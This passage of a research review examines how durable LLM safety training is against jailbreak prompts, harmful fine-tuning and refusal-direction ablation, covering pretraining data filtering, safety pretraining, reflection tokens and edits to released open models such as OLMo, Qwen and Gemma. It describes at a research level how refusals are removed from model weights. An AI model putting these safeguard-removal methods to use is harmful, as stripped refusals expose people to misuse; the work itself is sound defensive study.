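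Leaving out those harmless examples raised the refusal rate to only 10.0% on XSTest, but from 1.6% to 54.4% on harmless jailbreak-style requests. A developer who tested only plainly worded requests would have missed almost all of the added refusals. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing safe requests into jailbreak training. Their Llama results suggest that this is risky advice for a general assistant, though it may suit a developer who cares only about attack success.

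Training can also damage abilities unrelated to refusal. Han and colleagues report that the simpler form of consistency training reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to single digits on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following. Their own method preserved much more of the model's ability.

### Safer against prompts, but still easy to fine-tune

More safety data can considerably improve resistance to jailbreaks if it includes both disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Resistance to harmful fine-tuning improves much less, as experiments by Hsiung and colleagues showed.

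Jailbreak prompts may exploit gaps in safety training, which would explain why better data helps more against them than against fine-tuning. An attacker who can only write prompts has to find an input that the training missed, and better data leaves fewer of those. Fine-tuning doesn't require such a gap because the attacker can train the model on plain harmful requests, so adding another thousand disguised requests to the safety data does little to prevent it.

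A company that keeps its weights private can therefore gain a lot from jailbreak data, as long as it also controls fine-tuning. But a good jailbreak score is not evidence that a downloaded model's safeguards are hard to remove.

Even for a private model, average success rates understate the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A tenfold cut in the chance per attempt, from 50% to 5%, lowers the chance of success within ten attempts only from 99.9% to 40%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better.

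The contrast between resistance to jailbreak prompts and resistance to fine-tuning rests mostly on separate studies of different models. A direct test would train a series of models on increasing amounts of jailbreak data, then measure both kinds of resistance in each. Qi, Panda and colleagues came closest to this by training on recovery examples, which helped against both an optimised jailbreak and harmful fine-tuning. The examples may have helped against fine-tuning because they taught the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. Most jailbreak data instead teaches a model to recognise more requests that it should refuse from the start.

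## Safety data during pretraining compared with safety data afterwards

In most of the experiments so far, researchers added safety data in post-training. Developers can also change the pretraining corpus, and "safety pretraining" can mean two different changes. One removes dangerous knowledge, so the model may try to answer a dangerous question but gets it wrong. The other adds text that teaches safe conduct, so the model could answer but declines.

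### Removing knowledge from the corpus

Harmful fine-tuning takes little training when it only has to unlock knowledge the model already has. But suppose a model never learned a thousand facts about dangerous pathogens, and an attacker trains it on answers that contain ten of them. The model may become willing to discuss the whole subject, but it still lacks the other 990 facts. To add them, the attacker has to find text that contains them and train on that too.

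*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. It used a body of biology research as a relatively harmless stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. An automatic filter removed the documents that contained several terms from a list, which were about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In the final stage of training, one version also used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

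The filtered models did worse on the target subject, with no measurable loss elsewhere. On multiple-choice questions that other models could not answer correctly from the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the two filtered models scored 34.7% and 33.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. To test whether the filter had merely removed practice with multiple-choice questions, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and one filtered model more practice. Both gained about 2 points, so the gap remained.

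For comparison, they applied post-training defences to the unfiltered model, using circuit breaking either alone or with latent adversarial training. Circuit breaking trains a model so that dangerous text no longer produces the same internal states. Before any fine-tuning, both defences worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on the multiple-choice questions.

The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the removed subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as the models with post-training defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

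However, filtering did not stop the models from answering well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Combining filtering with circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. Adding documents with deliberate errors about the subject gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and sometimes raised the models' scores.

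O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that their models are small and had no chat training, that the questions test only factual knowledge, and that a different attack might work better. They add that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, because anyone able to run a hundred steps can usually run thousands.

### The price of putting it back

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) expect data to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing. They put the computing for one of the 305-million-token attacks at only about $50, assuming that the attacker already has suitable text. The public tests and datasets they drew on cost more than $200,000 to make, and text with truly dangerous detail would probably be harder to obtain.

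Maiwald and colleagues ran their own filtering experiments on proteins, a domain where data is easy to get. A protein language model learns from amino acid sequences much as a chat model learns from text, by predicting the parts hidden from it. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, each on about 315 billion tokens, with and without viral proteins. In all but the smallest models, filtering clearly worsened predictions about viral proteins but hardly affected predictions about others. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins as they got larger.

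The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed proteins until they predicted viral sequences as well as the unfiltered ones. This took 0.3 to 0.4 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) for the model with 150 million weights, 4.1 to 4.6 for the 650 million model, and 14 to 24 for the 3 billion model. The most expensive fine-tuning run cost less than $80. Pretraining the largest model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, so undoing the filter for that model took at most about 0.4% as much computing.

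The computing needed for removal still rose faster than model size. A model with 20 times as many weights needed at least 30 times as much computing, partly because a larger model needs more computing for each token and partly because it had a larger gap to close. A filter might therefore be a more serious obstacle in much larger models, although each result comes from a single training run and the largest model has only 3 billion weights.

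These findings are compatible with those of O'Brien and colleagues. In both domains the computing is cheap, and how durable the filter is depends on how hard the missing data is to find. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so filtering them out gives little protection against someone with modest skills and budget.

A filter also works only if the model cannot infer the missing knowledge from what remains. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others, so they inferred little about one family from another. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that models did infer missing knowledge in an invented medical world. The training text described which drugs led to which outcomes, and a harmful request asked how to cause a bad outcome. The filter removed text that went from a bad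 outcome to its cause but kept warnings that went from a drug to its side effects.

A small model trained on the filtered text, then trained to refuse, still answered 43.2% of harmful requests after benign fine-tuning, evidently because it could turn the warnings in that text into harmful answers. Removing every mention of a bad outcome from the text brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Developers who want a model to warn people about dangers may therefore have to keep training text that contains much of what an attacker needs.

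### Text that teaches conduct

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept much of the harmful material but changed how the corpus presented it. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). A language model rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the risks involved. For example, it turned a page about a lynching into a conversation between a parent and child. It turned the worst documents into dialogues in which one speaker refuses a harmful request, then rewrote those dialogues as articles about ethics.

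The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different data mixtures, then gave them the same kind of safety training. After that training, nearly all harmful requests failed on every model they compared. The table shows attack success rates after further fine-tuning on school mathematics.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
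| Safest documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with articles about ethics | 20.0% |

Pretraining data affected how much of a model's safety training survived. The rewritten documents lowered the rate by 10.2 points, the refusal dialogues by 8.5, and the articles about ethics by 5.1. Maini and colleagues credit the articles with the largest gain, but these figures, which are their own, do not support that.

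Training on only the safest documents did worse than no filtering. This seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so filtering them out removes it. A model needs no particular facts to be willing to comply with a harmful request, and it may not learn to recognise harmful text if it has never read any. O'Brien and colleagues also tested two of Maini and colleagues' models. The one pretrained on filtered data was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the one pretrained on unfiltered data, and it was more vulnerable to prompts that contained several examples of compliance.

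The full recipe also inserts a warning tag at random places in harmful documents. SafeBeam, a matching method for generating text, then drops the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. After the mathematics training, the attack success rate was about 8% with tags in pretraining, compared with about 30% when the tags appeared only in fine-tuning. This is weak evidence about timing, because the model with early tags probably also had the rewritten documents, refusals and articles, since its score is nearly identical to the 8.4% that the team reports for the full recipe. Anyone who downloads the model can generate text without SafeBeam.

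These results all concern benign fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the released model, SafeLM, on harmful examples, and it then complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, or more than 60% with SafeBeam. Text about conduct can substantially reduce accidental damage to alignment without stopping a deliberate attack. Most of the experiments with larger post-training datasets found the same.

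### When to start

If earlier safety data has a more lasting effect, starting as soon as possible should work best. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the same interventions and model size. They pretrained models on 600 billion tokens, starting with only safe documents and switching to the full set of interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth model was trained only on safe documents throughout.

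| Measure | Safest start |
|---|---|
| Before post-training, ordinary generation | 20% or 60% |
| After safety training, ordinary generation | 20% or 60% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics, ordinary generation | 20% |
| The same three tests with SafeBeam | 0% |
| Automatically optimised jailbreaks, with SafeBeam | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, and a model that sees tags from the start has longer to learn that link. A simple classifier was also better at separating harmful from harmless text when it used the internal states of models with early interventions. For ordinary generation, Sam and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model may need general competence in language before it can learn more than superficial safety rules. The jailbreak result complicates the explanation for SafeBeam, because a later start did better there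 even with the tags in use.

The starting time also changes the amount of safety data. A model gets the interventions for all 600 billion tokens if they start at 0% of pretraining, for 480 billion if they start at 20%, and for 240 billion if they start at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but note that more intervention data did not consistently make models safer. That rules out the explanation that only the amount matters, but it does not show how much of any difference comes from timing. The error bars also reflect only repeated sampling of answers, not variation between pretraining runs.

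Tice and colleagues found that starting late with much less data could work nearly as well. Their documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered the rate at which a base model chose the misaligned option from 45% to 9%. On questions with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing discussion of AI from the corpus lowered the 45% rate only to 31%. After post-training, and with a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the extra documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

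These models were trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of such documents throughout pretraining. Tice and colleagues also trained a finished base model on 500 million tokens of these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. Although this was only about a tenth as many tokens of the documents, the misalignment rates after post-training were almost the same, at 15.2% for the late addition and 13.2% for the models that had the documents throughout pretraining.

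The improvement persisted through further fine-tuning on benign data. But it did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. None of these results measure refusals.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, designed the cleanest comparison of early and late data. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for an assistant, and had a language model comment on about 10% of the pretraining documents from that assistant's point of view. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.5% of the training text. The researchers included the comments throughout pretraining for one model and only in the final stage, known as midtraining, for another. Both models were trained to predict exactly the same tokens, but the late model's training repeated the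 documents as context for the comments.

When both models had 3 billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens, the early model chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the late one. Adding the comments late did not improve on ordinary pretraining in this test. For smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the early model's advantage was only about 4 points. The late model was at least as resistant to jailbreaks, so early timing helped with choices between values but not with refusals.

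The same split appeared after further training. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 60,000 chemistry examples with no safety content. Every model got worse on values, but those with early comments still did better than the others. The share of plain harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought the rate back to about 2% for every model. Mixing similarly protected refusals in the experiments by Hsiung and colleagues.

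Late data worked very well for Tice and colleagues but not for Minder and colleagues, and the reason is unclear. Tice and colleagues had written thousands of documents for each of many test questions, whereas nothing in Minder and colleagues' training text targeted the dilemmas. Late data may be enough to teach a model how an AI system should act in familiar kinds of scenario, while broader values may take longer to learn. The advantage of early data also appeared in the dilemmas only when the post-training answers came from the same constitution as the comments, so a developer who used ordinary answers could lose much of the benefit.

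### The same reflections in one stage or two

Li and colleagues looked more directly at whether safety training survives a harmful attack. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, splits each document into passages of up to about 100 words and labels each one as safe, or as unsafe with a category such as violence. The label comes right after the passage, and if it is unsafe, a marker then ends the text. The answers used in supervised fine-tuning have the same format. A model trained this way checks each passage after writing it and can stop partway through a harmful answer.

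One study pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and compared using reflections in both pretraining and post-training with using them in post-training only. The model with both recognised 91.2% of unsafe answers, against 80.4% for the other, but raised slightly more false alarms. Models with both were also more resistant to jailbreaks at every size tested, from 135 million to 4 billion weights. The gap in recognising unsafe answers narrowed as models grew, so larger models may need fewer reflections in pretraining.

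Both models withstood benign fine-tuning. Under harmful fine-tuning, the model that had learned reflections in both pretraining and post-training kept producing them much longer than the model that had learned them only in post-training, which soon stopped. This is some of the best evidence that pretraining can make safe behaviour harder to remove by a deliberate attack.

The conditions favoured the defence, however. Li and colleagues assumed that a company controls both the fine-tuning and the use of the model. They mixed about 30 examples from each model's own supervised fine-tuning data into the attack data. For the reflection models, they also changed the chat format so that every answer began with a reflection. With both measures, the model trained in both stages complied with 7.0% of harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning. Without them, it complied with 79.5%. Even after benign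 fine-tuning, removing the measures raised the rate from zero to 20.8%.

Reflections in pretraining could therefore make a fine-tuning service considerably safer, but they do little for an open-weight model, since its users can skip both measures. Li and colleagues tried to fix this by adding to each reflection a short logical link between passages. The change improved resistance to jailbreaks but did not prevent the loss under unrestricted fine-tuning.

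### Refusal ablation after safety pretraining

Adding different kinds of safety text might also spread refusal over more internal directions, making refusal harder to ablate. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested six of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-weight checkpoints and four other open models. They asked each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless questions before and after removing one direction from its internal states.

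The checkpoint trained on safe and rewritten documents had the highest refusal rate on harmful requests before ablation, but ablation removed many of those refusals. Checkpoints trained on the same mixture plus either warning tags or refusal dialogues lost fewer refusals, and the checkpoint with every ingredient lost the fewest. The researchers conclude that training on refusals alone is fragile, but none of the six checkpoints was trained on refusal dialogues without the rewritten documents.

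With 50 harmful questions, a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the test can detect only large differences between checkpoints. The attack may also have been weak. According to their description, the researchers subtracted each group's own average state from the harmful and harmless prompts, then looked for the main direction of variation. This removes the difference between the two averages, which is how the refusal direction is usually defined. The edit still suppressed refusals in several models, but it suppressed none in Qwen3. A model that resists this edit may not resist one that targets the refusal direction more accurately.

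Minder and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they ablated the standard refusal direction. This destroyed resistance to harmful requests in all their models, and those with comments in pretraining lost the most. One possible reason is that a clearer internal representation of harm is easier for an attacker to target. The models with comments in pretraining still did better than the others on the constitution and the moral dilemmas. Safety pretraining can apparently have a lasting effect on a model's choices even when its refusals remain easy to remove.

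### Amount, variety, timing or missing knowledge

Any advantage of safety data in pretraining could come from its amount, variety or timing. Filtering has a separate advantage, which is that the model lacks the knowledge that was filtered out. Most of these studies change more than one of these factors at once. For example, the two-stage reflection model's training included verdicts from an earlier point than the other model's, but it also included hundreds of millions more of them, on a far wider range of subjects.

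Timing is the easiest factor to isolate, and Minder and colleagues isolated it by moving the same comments from early to late in training. Their result suggests that timing matters for values but very little for refusals. They did not test harmful fine-tuning, so their result cannot explain why reflections in both stages lasted longer under that attack.

These studies also provide some evidence on the amount of safety data. A model that read every comment twice, once during pretraining and again in midtraining, followed the constitution about as well as one that read them once from the start. In post-training, the researchers varied the share of safety examples from 0% to 60% of 300,000 conversations. Attack success fell sharply with the first examples but only modestly further beyond 5%, or 15,000 examples, and scores on values hardly changed. Maini and colleagues tried three densities of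 warning tag, and the middle one worked best. These tests show diminishing returns for safety or for resistance to benign fine-tuning, but not how the effort needed for a harmful attack changes with the amount of data.

The content of the added text also matters. When Minder and colleagues replaced the first-person comments with third-person ones or plain summaries in the training data of smaller models, the models followed the constitution hardly better than models trained without comments, so adding more text is not enough by itself. Restricting the comments to harmful documents, or to harmless ones, also weakened the effect. This is consistent with varied contexts helping, but restricting the comments would normally also reduce their number. A fair test would compare the same number of comments spread over many subjects and over a few.

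To test whether a filter's durability comes from missing knowledge, researchers could fine-tune a filtered model and an unfiltered one on examples that teach compliance but contain none of the removed facts. If only the unfiltered model became dangerous, the durability would come from missing knowledge rather than a stronger habit of refusing. O'Brien and colleagues came close to this test with the Wikipedia text, which restored nothing in the filtered models but did not teach compliance either.

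None of these studies varies the amount of safety data in pretraining while keeping its timing and variety fixed, so they don't establish whether more of it makes refusals harder to remove. Measuring how hard refusals are to remove from each model in such an experiment would give a value of γ for pretraining data to compare with the rough 0.2 to 0.4 for post-training data. At these model sizes, each additional point on the curve would require pretraining another model from scratch.

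## Whether newer released models lose their refusals less easily

Comparing released models is much cheaper than pretraining new ones. If safety data makes alignment harder to remove, and developers add more of it with each generation, newer models should lose their refusals less easily than older ones.

Released models are difficult to use for testing whether more safety data makes alignment harder to remove, because few developers publish how much they used and a new release usually changes much more than its safety data. There are also few comparable models. With only five, the correlation between the amount of safety data and how hard alignment is to remove has to be stronger than about 0.88 to pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance.

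### Five pairs of releases

In November 2026, Young compared an older and a newer release from each of four families of open models with 22 to 32 billion weights, and also compared a smaller pair of Qwen models. Young edited every model to remove its refusals, using the same search budget for each edit, then tested it on 972 held-out harmful prompts. The direction-based edits erase one or a few refusal directions, while the optimisation-based edit searches for a weight change without first estimating a direction.

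The table gives the percentage of prompts refused, with the older model first. The direction-based column averages three edits, or four for the small pair. The last column gives the result for whichever edit left the fewest refusals, since a determined attacker would choose that one.

| Pair | Before editing | Direction-based | Optimisation-based | Most effective edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3.8 27B | 76.8 → 89.9 | 31.3 → 42.1 | 6.1 → 40.4 | 3.9 → 14.0 |
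| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 88.3 → 89.3 | 61.4 → 66.1 | 26.6 → 0.6 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2 → 84.1 | 21.5 → 58.3 | 13.3 → 10.8 | 3.6 → 10.8 |
| Mistral Small 2409, 3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6 | 14.5 → 13.2 | 4.9 → 4.2 | 3.7 → 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B | 72.1 → 88.5 | 24.8 → 42.1 | 4.7 → 18.9 | 4.7 → 18.0 |

After direction-based edits, the newer models kept anywhere from 1 point less refusal to 37 points more than their predecessors. After the optimisation-based edit, they kept anywhere from 26 points less to 34 points more. Across the four larger pairs, the newer models kept 12.8 points more on average after direction-based edits, but the 95% interval runs from −13.9 to +39.5, so these pairs do not establish a general trend.

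Testing only one edit can make a model seem much more resistant than it is. Gemma 4 refused 89.3% of the prompts before one direction-based edit and 90.1% after it, but only 0.6% after the optimisation-based edit.

The difference between old and new models is smaller when an attacker can try every edit. After the most effective edit, the newer model refused more often than the older one in four of the five pairs, but the largest gap was about 13 percentage points, and no newer model refused more than 18% of the prompts. A longer attack would probably reduce refusals further. Other people had already published edited versions of some of these models, and one version of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7% of the prompts, compared with 10.8% for Young's best version. The published versions that refused less often than Young's had average general ability scores within a point of the original models' scores.

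Some newer models also refused more after editing because they refused more to begin with. Before any editing, the newer Qwen and Mistral models refused 13 to 18 points more than their predecessors. After subtracting that difference, the increase from older to newer model under direction-based editing nearly disappears in both Qwen pairs, and the Mistral result becomes a 19-point decrease. The two OLMo models started less than a point apart, so their initial refusal rates cannot explain the 37-point gap between them after editing.

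### How much could be chance

The search for a good edit is partly random. When Young repeated every search on the small Qwen pair with a different random seed, the share of prompts refused changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. After the optimisation-based edit, the newer small model kept 14 points more refusal than the older one with the first seed, but no more than the older one with the second.

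Young ran each search on the larger models only once, and so had to assume that their results would vary about as much as those of the two small models. The standard deviation could plausibly be a constant 9.2 points per run, or it could be proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of prompts refused, because a model that refuses almost nothing has little room to vary. Young estimates the multiplier at 0.83, which gives a standard deviation of about 21 points when a model refuses half the prompts and 4 points when it refuses 5%. The repeated runs fit both assumptions about equally well.

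Only the OLMo increase after direction-based edits exceeded run-to-run variation under both assumptions. With the constant standard deviation, its 95% interval was 22 to 52 points. The 34-point Qwen increase and the 26-point Gemma decrease after the optimisation-based edit exceeded run-to-run variation only with the constant standard deviation. If the multiplier is at the upper end of its uncertain range, the OLMo increase no longer exceeds run-to-run variation either.

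The OLMo result also held up better than others when Young changed the prompts. Of the 972 prompts, 200 were requests for malicious code that Young had compiled, and the rest came from public test sets. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model kept 49 points more refusal than the older one on the code prompts but 7 points less on the public ones. The newer OLMo model kept 5 points more on the code prompts and 45 points more on the public ones. The main automatic judge came from OLMo's own developer, but a second judge also found an increase of 32 points.

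### The safety data in the two OLMo recipes

OLMo is the best test case because the Allen Institute publishes its post-training data. The two models also have the same size and number of layers.

Ettinger and colleagues drew the 110,295 safety prompts in the newer model's supervised stage from three collections: 49,965 from WildJailbreak, 49,373 from WildGuardMix and 10,957 from CoCoNot, a set about when a model should not comply. They started that stage from a version trained to write out its reasoning, rather than from a base model. That version had already learned from 86,224 safety prompts from the same three collections, so many prompts probably appeared twice, with different answers.

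The older model's number of safety prompts has to be estimated. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the OLMo 2 technical report, lists 866,138 prompts in the supervised mixture for the 32-billion-weight model. Young notes that both OLMo generations include about 50,000 WildGuardMix prompts, although the OLMo 2 figure comes from the mixture for smaller models. The developers removed about 73,000 prompts from that mixture for the 32-billion-weight model, but they were mainly targeting mentions of date cutoffs and unreliable mathematics answers. OLMo 2 followed an earlier recipe called Tülu 3, and the Olmo 3 team reused Tülu 3's safety prompts. If the other two collections were also about the same size in both generations, the older model had roughly 110,000 safety prompts.

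| | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts in the main supervised stage | about 110,000 (estimate) | 110,295 |
| All prompts in that stage | 866,138 | 2,152,112 |
| Safety share | about 13% | 5% |
| Safety prompts in the earlier reasoning stage | no such stage | 86,224 |
| Refusal left after direction-based edits | 21.5% | 58.3% |
| Refusal left after the optimisation-based edit | 13.3% | 10.8% |

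Whether the amount of safety data grew depends on how we count it. The number of prompts in the main supervised stage hardly changed. If we include the reasoning stage, the newer model has 196,519 examples, almost 1.8 times the estimate for the older model. As a share of the main mixture, safety data fell by more than half. The 37-point increase could therefore mean that more safety data helps, that the amount makes no difference, or that a smaller share is better.

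The wording of the answers may have changed more than the number of prompts. The Olmo 3 team replaced answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1, which could have given the refusals different openings. Young mentions more varied openings as one possible explanation, citing Labunets's experiment on a small OLMo 2 model. However, Young did not measure how many directions refusal occupied in either of the larger models. This explanation would fit the fact that the newer model was much more resistant to direction-based edits but no more resistant to the optimisation-based one.

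Architecture is another possible cause. Most layers of the newer model attend only to a limited stretch of recent text. Both OLMo models also have a design feature that partly weakens direction-based edits. When Young adjusted one of the edits for this feature, the gap between the two releases was 57 points instead of 61, so the feature explains little of the gap for that edit.

### What later training does to the same safety data

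The OLMo reports also show how much a model's safety can change after it has learned from its safety examples. Both teams averaged several safety tests into a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. After supervised training, the four OLMo 2 models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, scored between 93.2 and 94.6. By the end of post-training, their scores ranged from 85.9 to 93.3, and the largest model scored lowest.

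Most of that model's loss came in its last training stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions with checkable constraints. Its safety score fell from 91.9 to 85.9 during this stage, so the developer's benign training weakened safety before anyone else modified the model. The corresponding stage for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct also included general chat, and its score rose slightly, from 88.9 to 89.5.

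Training without dedicated safety data can also raise the score. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 scored 68.8 at its first release. Its developers then continued reinforcement learning on the same collection of mathematics, coding, instruction-following and chat prompts, which has no safety category, and the resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 83.6. Some of the chat prompts may have involved harmful requests, but the number of labelled safety examples was the same for both versions.

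These scores measure starting safety and don't directly measure durability. They do suggest that the OLMo result may also have arisen because the last stage of the older recipe left the model's refusals easier to remove. The two models refused almost the same share of Young's prompts before editing, so an ordinary test did not reveal any such weakness.

Someone could test this by applying the same edits to versions of OLMo 2 saved before and after its last training stage. If the earlier version still refused much more often after the edits, the last stage would explain at least part of the difference between the two releases. If both versions lost their refusals equally easily, something else would have to explain it.

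The OLMo pair shows that a new release can become much more resistant to one family of edits even if it refuses no more often before the edits and safety data makes up no larger a share of its main supervised stage. Many things changed between the two releases, so a single pair cannot show which change was responsible, or how resistance would have changed if only the number of safety prompts had grown. Young did not test fine-tuning, so the comparison also doesn't show whether the newer model is harder to fine-tune into compliance.

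### Comparisons across more models

According to Young's summary of an earlier study, how easily refusals could be removed from 24 open models depended more on the safety-training method and architecture than on model size.

In a rough check of Young's figures, models that refused more before an attack also tended to refuse more after it. Across the ten original models, the correlation between refusal before editing and average refusal after the three direction-based edits applied to all of them is about 0.7. Part of this is automatic, because a model that rarely refuses to begin with has few refusals to keep. But the correlation between refusal before editing and the fraction of it that remains is still about 0.6. For the optimisation-based edit, the correlation with refusal before editing is weaker, at about 0.5.

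The pattern disappears when we compare changes within each pair. The pairs with the largest rise in starting refusal did not have the largest rise in refusal after direction-based edits. The correlation between the two changes is about −0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero with only five pairs. Starting refusal may therefore help identify families that are hard to edit, such as Gemma, without causing the difficulty. A buyer comparing two models could treat higher starting refusal as weak evidence that a model is harder to edit, but a developer could not assume that training a model to refuse more would make its refusals harder to remove.

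*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fine-tuning attacks and defences, then tested representative ones under the same conditions. The success of an attack depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with its size. Some weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models had less effect on modern open ones. This may not mean that newer models keep their refusals better, because the survey discusses such attacks largely as a way to plant hidden behaviour, not to remove refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless examples could still weaken the alignment of instruction-tuned models. How well a defence worked depended on the model's architecture and the state of its alignment.

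The experiments by Hsiung and colleagues give a cleaner comparison, because the same safety data gave Llama 2 7B some protection against harmful fine-tuning but Gemma 2 9B none. So the number of safety examples probably doesn't reliably predict how durable alignment is across unrelated models, even if every developer published that number.

The public OLMo data makes a much better experiment possible. Researchers could repeat the Olmo 3 post-training with a tenth, a third and all of its safety prompts, replacing the missing ones with ordinary prompts to keep the total amount of training the same. They could then attack each version with the same edits and the same harmful fine-tuning, using several random seeds. A second series could keep the number of safety prompts fixed and vary only the wording of the refusals. This would take far less computing than pretraining a new model for each version,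 and it would separate the effect of the amount of safety data from the effects of other changes that come with a new release.
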